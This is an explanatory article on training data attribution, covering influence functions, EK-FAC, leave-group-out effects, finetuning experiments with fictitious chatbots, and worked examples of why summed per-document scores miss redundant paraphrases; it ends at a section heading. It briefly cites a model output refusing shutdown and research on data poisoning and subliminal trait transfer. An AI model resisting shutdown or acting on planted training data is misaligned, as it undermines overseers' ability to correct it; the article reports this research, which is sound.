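# Influence spread thinly across many training documents, and what ranking documents one by one can miss

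## How training documents are credited for what a model does

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning research that tries to identify which training data caused a model to behave as it does. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from text such as web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. Developers split this text into training documents, and a large model trains on many millions of them. The finished model runs without these documents, so when it produces something odd or alarming, nobody can simply look up the source.

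Researchers trace a model's outputs to its training documents for different reasons. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) is motivated by labeling errors and outliers in datasets too large to curate. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were more concerned with safety. They looked for the training text behind outputs such as a chatbot's refusal to be switched off ("I do not consent to being shut down"). Anthropic's summary of that work for general readers, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), explains that if a model splices together passages from its training data, the documents that most influenced an output should contain near-copies of it. A looser, thematic link would suggest that the model has formed more general concepts.

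Most methods give every training document a score, and the researcher reads the documents that score highest. This is sensible if a handful of documents produced most of the behavior. But some behaviors seem to come from hundreds of documents that each have very little influence, and for those behaviors a list of individual documents may be the wrong thing to read.

### Loss, gradient and query

A language model is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that actually came next, and is higher when the model gave that token a lower probability. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the training documents.

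To adjust the model, the training software computes a gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The software then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A document therefore affects the model only through its gradients. Gradients from all documents act on the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which document changed which parameters.

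The query is the output whose causes a researcher wants to find, or the prompt and output together. An influence score is the number an attribution method gives to one document for one query. Grosse and colleagues used the prompt and output together, and measured the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the output after that prompt. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a score of 1 on this scale means the document raises the log-probability of the output by 1, which makes the output about 2.7 times as likely.

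### Removing documents and retraining

The most direct way to define a document's credit is as the change in the model's result on a query when the model is retrained from the start without that document. This change is the document's leave-one-out effect. When a whole set of documents is removed at once, the change is the set's leave-group-out effect.

Leave-one-out effects are easy to define, but measuring them for a whole corpus takes far too much compute because each training example requires its own retraining run, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. Measuring group effects takes even more because there are so many possible groups. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every set of 10 points from a dataset of only 100 would take roughly 200 days at a millionth of a second per set. Retraining a language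 model for each set would take much longer.

A researcher who already suspects a particular group of 300 documents can measure their combined effect by deleting all of them and retraining once, or a few times to average out the randomness of training. Measuring the 300 leave-one-out effects would take 300 retrainings. Testing a group therefore takes far less retraining, but it is hard to know which group to test.

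### What an influence function estimates

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The method calculates how fast the model's behavior on the query would change if a document's weight in the training loss changed slightly, then extends that rate in a straight line to a weight of zero. Because the line is straight, the estimated effects of adding a second copy of a document and removing the only copy are the same size with opposite signs.

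The calculation compares the document's gradient with the query's. If the parameter changes that lower the loss on the document also make the query more likely, the document gets a positive score. But the model still has to fit all the other documents, which limits how much its parameters can change to fit this one. The calculation corrects for this with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters.

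The loss around the trained parameters is shaped roughly like a valley. Extra weight on one document barely shifts the parameters in steep directions, where a small move makes the model much worse on the rest of the data, but shifts them a long way in directions that are almost flat. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian shrinks it in the steep directions and stretches it in the flat ones. The result is an estimate of where the parameters would settle.

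Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large model. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it would have more than 10²¹ entries for the largest model Grosse and colleagues studied, which has 52 billion parameters. Older methods avoid writing out the matrix and approximate the answer iteratively, often over thousands of steps that each take at least as much computation as a gradient. An approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) made influence functions practical at this size. It treats the network's layers as independent. Within each layer, it builds the large matrix from two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the strength of the curvature along each of the resulting directions. The small matrices take little computation to invert. In tests,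 Grosse and colleagues got estimates about as accurate as those of the older methods, orders of magnitude faster.

### Why people read only the top of the ranking

Even with EK-FAC, researchers still have to compute a gradient for every candidate document. Doing that for an entire corpus costs about as much as the original training, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and a naive approach would cost that much again for each new query. To avoid this, they tried keeping only the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They also tried taking a large unfiltered sample and processing many queries in a single pass.

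Ruis and colleagues took the second route, with 80 queries per model and a sample of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. One person reading full-time at an ordinary pace would need around sixty years to get through that sample, so the researchers, like nearly everyone, looked at the top of the ranking. For each query, they had a larger language model search the 500 highest-ranked documents, and they checked its hits by hand. Those 500 documents are one in ten thousand of the sample and together are about as long as two novels.

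Top-k attribution ranks the documents by influence score and examines only the k highest. Increasing k requires no new gradients, since every document in the sample already has a score, and it need not take much human time if language models do the reading. But reading more documents one at a time does not by itself show which of them belong together.

### Learning from a description

Out-of-context reasoning makes this problem pressing. It is the use of information learned in training that is neither in the prompt nor directly cued by it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it by finetuning a language model, that is, training it further, on a small dataset that described several fictitious chatbots. One description said that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. The team then prompted the model to reply as Pangolin to a question in English.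 It replied in German, although the prompt did not mention German and the dataset held no examples of Pangolin's replies. In a harder version, the prompt named only Latent AI, the company that supposedly makes Pangolin, so the model had to combine two facts from different documents. Success depended on paraphrasing, and the finetuning data gave each description in 300 different wordings.

In that harder version, the document about German may share no keywords with the prompt, so a filter based on shared words could discard the decisive documents before anyone scores them.

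Definitions of out-of-context reasoning vary. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, requires that the model reach a conclusion by non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in its context window, the text it is given. Berglund and colleagues required that a training document influence the output and have a non-obvious connection to the prompt. A footnote to one of their examples adds the assumption that the model would have answered differently without training on the document "or a document with the same information". Deleting one Pangolin paraphrase leaves 299 others, so the model will very probably still answer in German. The footnote's counterfactual therefore describes a leave-group-out effect, the effect of removing the whole set.

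### Two ways to miss a group

Influence is thinly spread across a group of documents when leaving the whole group out of training would change the model's behavior a lot, but leaving out any one document would change it only a little. Ranking documents one by one can miss such a group in two ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

Even when every score is right, a researcher can miss the combined influence of many documents by not adding up their scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 paraphrases of the Pangolin description each score 1 for a German reply, while 500 other documents, unrelated to Pangolin or to one another, each score 2 or more. A researcher who reads only the top 500 documents will not see any of the paraphrases. Yet the paraphrases' scores total 300, and in this example removing them all would change the query by 300.

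If one unit is a hundredth of a point of log-probability, each paraphrase makes the German reply about 1% more likely, and all 300 together make it about twenty times as likely. The 500 documents ranked above them have a larger total, at least 1,000 units, so the ranking is correct. But those documents have no common subject, so a reader who goes through them one by one finds 500 small, separate explanations and misses the one fact that accounts for 300 units. Summing the scores of the paraphrases as a group solves this, and the sum is easy to compute once somebody has thought of the group.

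In the other failure, the scores themselves are too small because the remaining documents compensate for the one removed. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a small neural network learns to separate clusters of red and blue points. Removing one point from a cluster of several doesn't move the boundary between the colors, so that point's leave-one-out effect is zero. Only a point alone in its cluster gets any credit. Adding up the scores doesn't help, because the total for a cluster of several points is still zero, however much the cluster as a whole affects the boundary.

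Less extreme cases occur in ordinary statistics. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved that in linear regression, removing every copy of a duplicated data point has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each copy alone, and that the ratio between the two has no upper limit. In terms of the valley, the reason is roughly that each copy makes the walls steeper in the direction in which all the copies push, so the weight of any one copy hardly matters. Removing all the copies also removes that steepness, but an influence function treats the curvature as fixed. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example without duplicates. They fit a line to five points, one of which has the most influence individually, but removing three of the others together flattens the line completely. They call such influence "masked".

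The error can also go the other way. Hu and colleagues construct cases in which two training points partly cancel each other, so that removing both has less effect than removing one. For related examples, though, the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that their combined effect is much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

Repetition causes trouble for attribution in language models as well as in toy classifiers and regressions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, finetuned a language model on invented facts and varied the number of differently worded documents that stated each one. For a fact with N documents, they measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top N. In one of their two tasks, the share for EK-FAC fell from 0.70 with 1 document per fact to 0.45 with 50. For TRAK,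 another gradient-based method, it fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1.

Either failure could produce a fall in rank like this, but Yu and colleagues attribute much of it to the scoring method. Standard methods average over all the tokens in a document when only a few express the fact, and the usual loss produces almost no gradient at tokens the model already predicts confidently. Changing both raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The weak gradient may itself result from redundancy among documents, since a model trained on fifty statements of a fact is likely to predict the fifty-first confidently.

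Removing the whole group and retraining can distinguish the two failures, which rank alone cannot do. If the query in the invented example changed by about 300, the scores were right and only needed to be added up. If it changed by 900, the scores had captured a third of the effect, and adding them up would not have recovered the rest.

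## Finetuning experiments: how many paraphrases a behavior needs

In a finetuning experiment, researchers write the documents themselves, so they know which group to remove. These experiments are therefore the most direct evidence that a behavior can depend on many documents at once. Berglund and colleagues' experiments with Pangolin and the other fictitious chatbots used GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, which are very weak models by today's standards. Their accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest, but the comparisons between training sets remain more informative.

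### Copies and paraphrases

The team tested the model on seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Aardvark replies to a country's name with its international calling code, and Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The team marked each reply right or wrong and averaged the results over the seven chatbots.

Berglund and colleagues first described each chatbot in a single sentence and finetuned the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of that sentence. Accuracy reached at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. Training on the data five times gave worse results than training on it once.

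The team then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, which ChatGPT wrote from a few handwritten sentences (such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), and accuracy rose to 17%. Adding worked examples from three other chatbots, from which the model could learn that a chatbot's description predicts its replies, raised accuracy to 37%. Without paraphrases, the worked examples did not raise accuracy above the baseline.

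The team also tested mixes of paraphrases and repeats, keeping the total number of documents fixed. Accuracy was about 0% with no paraphrases and clearly above the baseline with 10%. If each chatbot's 300 documents had the same mix, about 30 paraphrases were enough for some effect, at least alongside 270 repeats of the same fact in fixed wording, which may also have contributed.

These averages combine very different results across tasks. With the worked examples included, GPT-3 produced Quokka's phrase every time, the right antonym for another chatbot 70% of the time and the right calling code 60% of the time. But under the standard prompt it never answered in German as Pangolin. Three hundred paraphrases were enough for one behavior and apparently too few for another, though the prompt also mattered. In the harder version, where the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker or another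 alias, GPT-3 failed at almost everything except German. With one wording of that prompt, it replied in German to most questions. LLaMA-13B had the best average in the harder version, at 9%.

The harder version relies on 300 documents that connect Pangolin with German and 200 that connect Pangolin with its aliases. Removing either group should make the German replies disappear. If so, each group's leave-group-out effect is about as large as the effect of removing both, and adding the two would count the same behavior twice. Berglund and colleagues did not run these removals, but the same reasoning applies to any behavior that needs two facts together.

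The descriptions did not have to dominate the training set. Accuracy fell only modestly when ordinary web text made up as much as 80% of the data. The remaining 20% is still a very large share by the standards of pretraining, the first stage of training on a general corpus.

### Removing every description of one chatbot

The same paper does include one experiment that removes a whole group of documents. The team finetuned LLaMA-7B on 300 descriptions of each of ten chatbots, and finetuned a second copy on the same data without the 300 descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than 10% of the documents. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Every prompt was a request, in English, for Pangolin to review a movie. A review could earn up to 1 point for positive sentiment, plus 10 if it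 was in German.

Over 50 runs of each kind, the models trained on the Pangolin descriptions finished with an average reward of 9.16, compared with 0.95 for the others, which learned to write glowing reviews but never learned to use German, which was rewarded.

This is a huge leave-group-out effect, but reinforcement learning probably magnified it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives occasionally. In the main experiment, LLaMA-7B had trained on much the same descriptions and answered in German about 9% of the time. That was often enough to hit the ten-point reward by chance, and German then spread quickly, reaching 88% of replies after 500 steps. The 300 descriptions may have made only a modest difference to the finetuned model, which reinforcement learning then turned into a nearly tenfold one. An attribution method that starts from the final model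 would have to trace the effect back through both reinforcement learning and finetuning.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar delayed effect in GPT-4o. They first finetuned the model on descriptions of three chatbots, with 300 questions and answers about each. One was Axolotl, an invented chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained the model in stages on replies with a growing proportion of such words. It adopted the habit more strongly than a model that went through the same stages without the descriptions.

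### Shifts too small to change the answer

Marking replies right or wrong can hide a real effect. If the probability of a German reply rises from 1% to 2%, the model will still nearly always answer in English. Meinke and Evans (2023) therefore measured probabilities directly in *Tell, Don't Show*, comparing models trained with and without a whole set of descriptions.

In their first experiment, they finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant refuses to give advice about ailing body parts but gives it about broken objects. For each run, they left a few body parts and objects out of the conversations and added statements about how the assistant should treat them. Some statements contradicted the pattern, for example by telling the assistant to give advice about a certain body part. Berglund and colleagues had found that redundant paraphrases help, so they used GPT-4 to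 write 200 paraphrases of each statement.

The descriptions moved the log-odds of advising over refusing by 0.58 nats (units of the natural logarithm) in the direction they called for, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36 over 20 runs. That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 1% chance of giving advice to 1.8%. (Meinke and Evans give 3%, but that would take about 1.1 nats.)

An effect of this size shows why nobody has measured paraphrases one at a time. If 200 phrasings had equal effects that added up, each would contribute about 0.003 nats. Narrowing the confidence interval from ±0.36 to ±0.003 by repetition alone would take nearly 300,000 training runs, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs. A design that held the random seed and the choice of body parts fixed would need fewer runs, but still a lot of them, to measure an effect that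 makes no visible difference to any answer.

The second experiment produced larger shifts. The models learned to write short profiles of teachers from various countries, in which, for instance, 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women. Descriptions that then claimed the opposite about a country missing from the profiles shifted the log-odds by 0.52 nats in the largest GPT-3 model and by 1.46 in Llama-2 7B. A shift of 1.46 nats would raise the probability of a female teacher from 20% to about 52%. Size made less difference than one might expect: the shifts in GPT-3 models with 0.4 to 175 billion parameters all fell between 0.18 and 0.52 nats.

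Meinke and Evans also tried descriptions that named only a country's largest cities, and then asked about the country. In Llama-2 7B the effect dropped to 0.45 nats, about a third of the original. So the documents that shape a model's profile of an Italian teacher can include some that never mention Italy, and a researcher who searched for the word "Italy" to find which documents to remove would miss them.

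### Facts that no single document states

Paraphrases all state the same fact, so a careful human reader would need only one. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) built training sets in which no single document is enough. In one set, each document gave the distance or direction from a city with a code name such as "City 50337" to a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 such documents for each of five unnamed cities. When asked afterwards which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, although none of the documents contained the answer.

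Three accurate distances are generally enough to fix a point on a globe. The distances here were slightly noisy, but 5,000 documents is still far more than the geometry requires. Treutlein and colleagues chose to train on that many and left finding the smallest sufficient number to future work.

In another of their tasks, the model trained on the results of single coin flips and then had to judge whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a handful of documents could not justify the answer. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave the 80% answer more probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The team could use these probabilities to identify which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

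The coin is an example of influence that is thinly spread but additive, at least for an ideal reasoner. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% coin by 8/7, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. The logarithms of these factors add, so if a model learned the same way, summing the small individual scores would recover the effect of the whole group.

Paraphrases are the opposite case for the same ideal reasoner. It needs only one of them, so the leave-one-out effects would add up to zero, as they did for the clusters of red and blue points. Real models evidently fall between these two cases. GPT-3 needed more than one phrasing, so the extra paraphrases were not redundant at the start of finetuning, but some of them may have become redundant by the end.

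Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, is even harder to trace by reading documents. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, produces data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A student model that starts from the same parameters trains on the lists and acquires the preference. A perfect attribution method would rank these lists at the top, but a person reading them would see only numbers. The reader could find the cause by noticing that all the lists came from one teacher, but couldn't learn that from any single list.

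The effect of a group of training examples also depends on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a set of harmful examples can have little effect alone but a much larger one when harmless examples are added, so the effects of the two sets are not additive.

Berglund and colleagues had seen a milder version of this dependence. In a separate experiment, two fictitious news sources gave conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots, and for 40 of them the data also showed which source was right. When asked about the other 20, the model nearly always repeated the description from the more reliable source, even if that source had been right only 75% of the time. So the effect of a description of one chatbot depended on documents about other chatbots.

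### How many documents are enough

The group sizes in these experiments are mostly conventions. Meinke and Evans used 200 phrasings and cited Berglund and colleagues for the idea, and Imran and colleagues adopted both the method and the number 300. None of the three teams compared training on 10, 30, 100 and 300 distinct paraphrases, with nothing else in the data stating the fact, to see how many the behavior needs. The 10% mix comes closest to this test. Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per invented fact from 1 to 50, but they did so to test how well attribution methods find those documents.

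Berglund and colleagues report that larger models needed less data, both to recall a description and to act on it. Data poisoning, the planting of training documents that make a model misbehave, also seems to require few documents. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number needed stays nearly constant across model sizes, even though larger models train on far more text. This suggests that the effect depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus.

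Planted documents are usually uniform and written for a purpose, so the result may not carry over to descriptions scattered through ordinary text. If it does, it is a problem for attribution methods that score only a random sample. Suppose 300 documents in a corpus of a billion produce some behavior. A random sample of 5 million documents, the size Ruis and colleagues used, would contain one or two of them on average, and no way of adding up scores can recover a group that is almost entirely missing from the sample.

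### One direction from many small updates

What finetuning changes inside a model may partly explain why the model needs hundreds of phrasings of a fact that it could take from one. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of finetuning on them. The model did worse, and going from 10 documents to 200 hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models probably work out the hidden fact during finetuning rather than piecing it together from memorized examples when asked.

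In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what finetuning adds to a model. They trained Gemma 3 12B on the city task, on a similar task with mathematical functions, and on one where the model learns to prefer risky or safe choices. They used LoRA, a form of finetuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only a small add-on. At a single layer, the add-on outputs a vector, a list of numbers that is added to the model's internal activations at each token.

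To see how much this vector depended on the text, Wang and colleagues compared the vectors for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along the same line. The add-on had in effect become a steering vector, which pushes the model in a fixed direction toward a concept. For the model trained on safe choices, the words most closely associated with that direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

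To check that the push causes the behavior, the team extracted the direction and added it to the original model without the rest of the add-on. On the function task, this also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably. They then trained a single vector instead of using LoRA, and it did as well as LoRA or better on all three tasks. In the city and function tasks, they added this vector only at the code name, so "constant" here means the same push wherever the name appears. They propose that the model already represents concepts such as Tokyo or caution, and that finetuning produces a push toward one of them.

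Wang and colleagues did not test the chatbot descriptions, and they did not follow what individual documents contributed. But a rough calculation shows how many small updates could build such a vector, and why copies might fail where paraphrases succeed. Suppose that each document changes the add-on by

a·v + eᵢ

where v is the direction that all the paraphrases share, a is a small positive number, and eᵢ is the part due to document i's particular wording. After n documents the shared part has grown to n·a. If the wording parts point in unrelated directions they largely cancel, and their total grows only like the square root of n.

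If each update has a shared part of length a and a wording part of length 20a, the shared part is barely noticeable after one document. After 300 paraphrases whose wording parts point in unrelated directions, the shared part has length 300a and the combined wording part about 346a, so they are nearly equal. With 300 copies of one sentence, the wording part is the same every time and grows as fast as the shared part. It is therefore still 20 times as large at the end, and the model has mostly learned that sentence.

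Under these assumptions, influence is spread thinly across the paraphrases. Leaving out one shortens the shared push by 1/300, while leaving out all of them removes it. The individual scores would also be roughly additive if the log-probability of the behavior rises steadily with the length of the push. Accuracy may not rise steadily, because a reply changes from English to German only when the push is long enough to make German more likely than English.

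The calculation is too simple in at least two ways. Real paraphrases share vocabulary, so their wording parts will not cancel as completely. The updates also shrink as the model becomes confident of the fact, which reintroduces redundancy. Wang and colleagues also found that vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds pointed in quite different directions, although training the vectors this way works. One document's contribution might therefore differ a lot from run to run even if the group's effect is stable.

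### Whether a few paraphrases do most of the work

The 300 paraphrases may have contributed very unequally. In an online discussion of the Pangolin paper, a reader asked whether diversity itself helped or a few paraphrases happened to have the right features. A team member replied that they had not investigated this, but guessed that the top few would produce most of the effect. The team member based this guess on Grosse and colleagues' finding that a small number of high-scoring documents account for much of the total influence, but called this only vague support and asked for more experiments. Another reply included a low-confidence guess that repeating the best 20 or so would work better than using all 300.

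If 20 of the 300 paraphrases produce the behavior, an accurate ranking could put them near the top, where someone would read them, but if all 300 contribute about equally, top-k attribution will probably miss them.

Neither Meinke and Evans, nor Treutlein and colleagues, nor Imran and colleagues tested this guess, though a test would take little compute. One could rank the paraphrases by influence score, then finetune one model on the top 20 and another on 20 chosen at random, repeating the paraphrases in each set to reach 300 examples. Without the random set, success with the top 20 might only mean that any 20 are enough.

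The 10% mix is a little like the random half of this test, assuming the team did not pick the paraphrases for quality, but it is inconclusive. If just 5 of the 300 paraphrases produced the whole effect, a random 30 would include at least one of them about 40% of the time. Over seven chatbots, that could be enough to raise average accuracy above 2%.

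## What a linear estimate loses when many documents say the same thing

Suppose that all 300 Pangolin paraphrases matter about equally. An influence function gives each one a small score, and the sum of the scores estimates the effect of removing all 300. The formula relies on two linear approximations, which make the scores additive whether or not the real effects are. When documents repeat one another, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

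### From reweighting a document to scoring it

Write θ for the list of all the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on a document z, and θ* for the parameters that minimize the average loss over the n training documents. The derivation, which Sindlinger and colleagues set out in full, starts by giving document z a little extra weight ε. Training then minimizes

average loss + ε · L(z, θ)

and ends at new parameters θ(ε). With ε = 0 these are the original θ*. With ε = −1/n the extra term cancels the document's share of the average, so θ(ε) is the result of training without it.

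At a minimum the gradient (written ∇) is zero, so for every value of ε

∇(average loss) + ε · ∇L(z) = 0

The left-hand side stays at zero as ε changes, so its derivative with respect to ε must be zero too:

(H + ε · ∇²L(z)) · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0

Here H is the Hessian of the average loss, and ∇²L(z) is the Hessian of the loss on document z alone. At ε = 0 the document's own Hessian drops out. Solving for the rate at which the parameters move gives

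dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The query is some function f of the parameters, such as the log-probability of an output. By the chain rule it changes at the rate

df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing the document means moving ε from 0 to −1/n. Multiplying the rate by −1/n gives the estimate:

change in the query when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The influence score is this number with its sign reversed, so a document that makes the output more likely gets a positive score. The examples below compare effects by size, ignoring sign.

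The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum. For large language models it doesn't, which causes separate problems.

### Why the scores add up

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that the estimate makes two linear approximations. First, it uses a straight line for the path the parameters follow as a document loses weight. The actual path is curved, partly because the document's own Hessian matters again as soon as ε is nonzero. Second, it treats the query as changing at a constant rate as the parameters move.

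To score a whole group, one reweights all its members at once. The only change in the formula is that the sum of the members' gradients replaces the single gradient:

(1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ (∇L(z₁) + ∇L(z₂) + … + ∇L(zₘ))

As Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *Groups Don't Move as One*, the same inverse Hessian multiplies every gradient. The expression therefore splits into one term per document, and the group's score is exactly the sum of its members' scores.

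A group's score is easy to compute because it is the sum of its documents' individual scores. Heo and colleagues stress that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining. If the formula allowed a nonlinear relationship either between the document weights and the parameters or between the parameters and the query, the group's score would also contain terms that depend on two or more documents jointly, and redundancy would appear in those terms.

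When the summed effect of a group of documents is near zero, each document may have a weak effect or, as Choi and colleagues observe, strong effects in opposite directions may cancel out.

An estimate based on a tiny reweighting may also be wrong about full removal. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, treat reweighting a document, removing it and replacing the data mixture as separate questions, and warn that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another. The effects of reweighting and removal are usually nearly proportional for a single document among millions, but they may not be for a group that contains most of the training data on a subject.

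### Three hundred paraphrases of a fact the model already knows

A simple curve shows how badly the total can fail. Suppose that the strength of a behavior after training on k paraphrases is

g(k) = 1 − exp(−k/50)

on a scale from 0 to 1. The first few paraphrases each add about 0.02. Later ones add less and less, because the model has already learned most of what they could teach it. The numbers are invented, but the shape is a natural one for repeated facts.

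With 300 paraphrases, the behavior is almost at full strength (0.998). Removing one paraphrase lowers it by about 0.00005, so the 300 individual effects add up to 0.015. Removing all 300 together lowers it by 0.998, about 66 times as much.

| Paraphrases in training | Effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 0.0074 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
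| 150 | 0.0010 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.00005 | 0.015 | 0.998 |

With 5 paraphrases, the sum of their individual influence estimates is nearly right. The sum peaks at around 50 paraphrases and then falls, so adding more makes the group look less important even though its real effect keeps growing.

The single effects in the table are exactly what perfect retraining would measure, and they total 0.0150 for the 300 paraphrases. An influence function, which uses the slope of the curve, would give a total of 0.0149. So in this example it estimates the leave-one-out effect very well, and making it more accurate would not help.

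Finding part of the group doesn't help much either. Removing 150 of the 300 paraphrases lowers the behavior by only 0.047, and a researcher would have to remove about 265 to halve it. Someone who found half the group, deleted it and retrained might reasonably conclude that these documents had little to do with the behavior.

Each added paraphrase raises the behavior by less than the one before, so the size and direction of a linear estimate's error depend on how many paraphrases the model has already seen. If it has seen none, adding the first raises the behavior by 0.0198. Multiplying this by 300 predicts a rise of 5.9, which is six times too large. The shrinking effect explains why Heo and colleagues say that summing individual estimates overestimates the benefit of adding near-duplicates, while *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues,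 2019) reports that summing tends to underestimate the effect of removing groups.

### When the sum is too large

Removal can also produce a total that is too large. Some behaviors appear only once the model has had enough evidence, as when a reply switches from English to German. Suppose that the strength of the behavior is

g(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k − 150)/20))

This S-shaped curve stays near 0 for small k, climbs steeply around k = 150 and levels off near 1. With 150 paraphrases, the behavior is at 0.5 and the slope is 0.0125 per document. Multiplying that slope by 150 gives an estimated drop of 1.9 from removing all the paraphrases, but the actual drop is just under 0.5. The estimate is nearly four times too large because it applies the same slope to every paraphrase, although the curve is that steep only when most of the others are present.

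With 300 paraphrases, the same curve gives a total of 0.008, while the true effect is 0.999. At about 193 paraphrases, the total happens to be right. A researcher who doesn't know the shape of the curve can't tell which of these cases applies.

Measuring the query differently can solve this particular problem. If the strength in the S-shaped example is a probability, its log-odds are (k − 150)/20, which is linear in k. Each paraphrase then adds 0.05 to the log-odds, and 150 of them add exactly 7.5. The linear estimate has no error here because all of its error came from approximating the query. Log-probability, the measure that Grosse and colleagues used, would not remove the error completely, since it levels off at zero as the probability approaches 1.

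Log-odds would also help with the first curve if it flattened only because a probability cannot exceed 1. But if it flattened because further paraphrases barely changed the model's parameters, the approximation of the parameter change would be wrong, and switching to log-odds would not fix it. That error affects even a query that is linear in the parameters.

### Identical copies in ridge regression

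Ridge regression is simple enough to show this exactly. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of a data point's features, x · θ, and chooses the weights θ to minimize half the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, (λ/2) times the squared length of θ. The penalty is a form of regularization, which discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. For this total loss the Hessian is

H = (sum of xxᵀ over all data points) + λI

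where xxᵀ is the matrix of products of pairs of features and I is the identity matrix. Working with the total loss instead of the average makes the factor 1/n disappear.

Suppose that the data contain m identical copies of a point with features x, and that the trained model's prediction for it is off by r. Each copy has the gradient r · x. For the prediction at x itself, the influence estimate of removing all m copies is therefore

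x · H⁻¹ (m · r · x) = m · h · r, where h = x · H⁻¹ x

Statisticians call h the leverage of the point. It measures how far the model's prediction at x would move if one copy's target value rose by 1.

The true effect is also easy to calculate. The Hessian of a squared loss is the same everywhere, so a single step with the right Hessian lands exactly on the new minimum. The right Hessian is the one that remains after the copies have gone, H − m · xxᵀ. A standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives

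(H − m · xxᵀ)⁻¹ x = H⁻¹ x / (1 − mh)

and so the true effect is

m · h · r / (1 − mh)

This is the influence estimate divided by 1 − mh. The estimate lacks that factor because the term for the copies' own curvature drops out of the derivation at ε = 0. The quantity mh lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 when the copies supply nearly all the data's curvature in their direction and the penalty is weak.

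When mh = 0.99, the estimate is 100 times too small. This happens, for example, when λ = 1 and the training data consists only of 99 copies of a point with a single feature equal to 1 and a target of 1. The model predicts 0.99 with the copies and 0 without them, but the influence estimates of the 99 copies add up to 0.0099.

Retraining exactly, with one copy removed at a time, hardly improves on this. With 98 copies the model predicts 98/99, a drop of about 0.0001, and 99 such drops add up to 0.01. Formulas that Hu and colleagues give for linear regression imply that the exact effect of removing one copy is its influence estimate divided by 1 − h, which is a tiny correction when h is 0.01. The large correction, 1/(1 − mh), appears only when all m copies are removed together.

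Adding one more term to the approximation doesn't fix it either. The missing factor is the series 1 + mh + (mh)² + …, and an influence function includes only the 1. A second-order correction to the parameters adds mh, which brings the factor to 1.99 when it should be 100.

Koh and colleagues derived the same factor for a wider class of linear models that includes logistic regression, where it is approximate. Before deriving it, they warned that there could be a cluster of points where "removing one of those points would not change the model by much", even though removing the whole cluster would change it substantially.

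### Paraphrases are not quite copies

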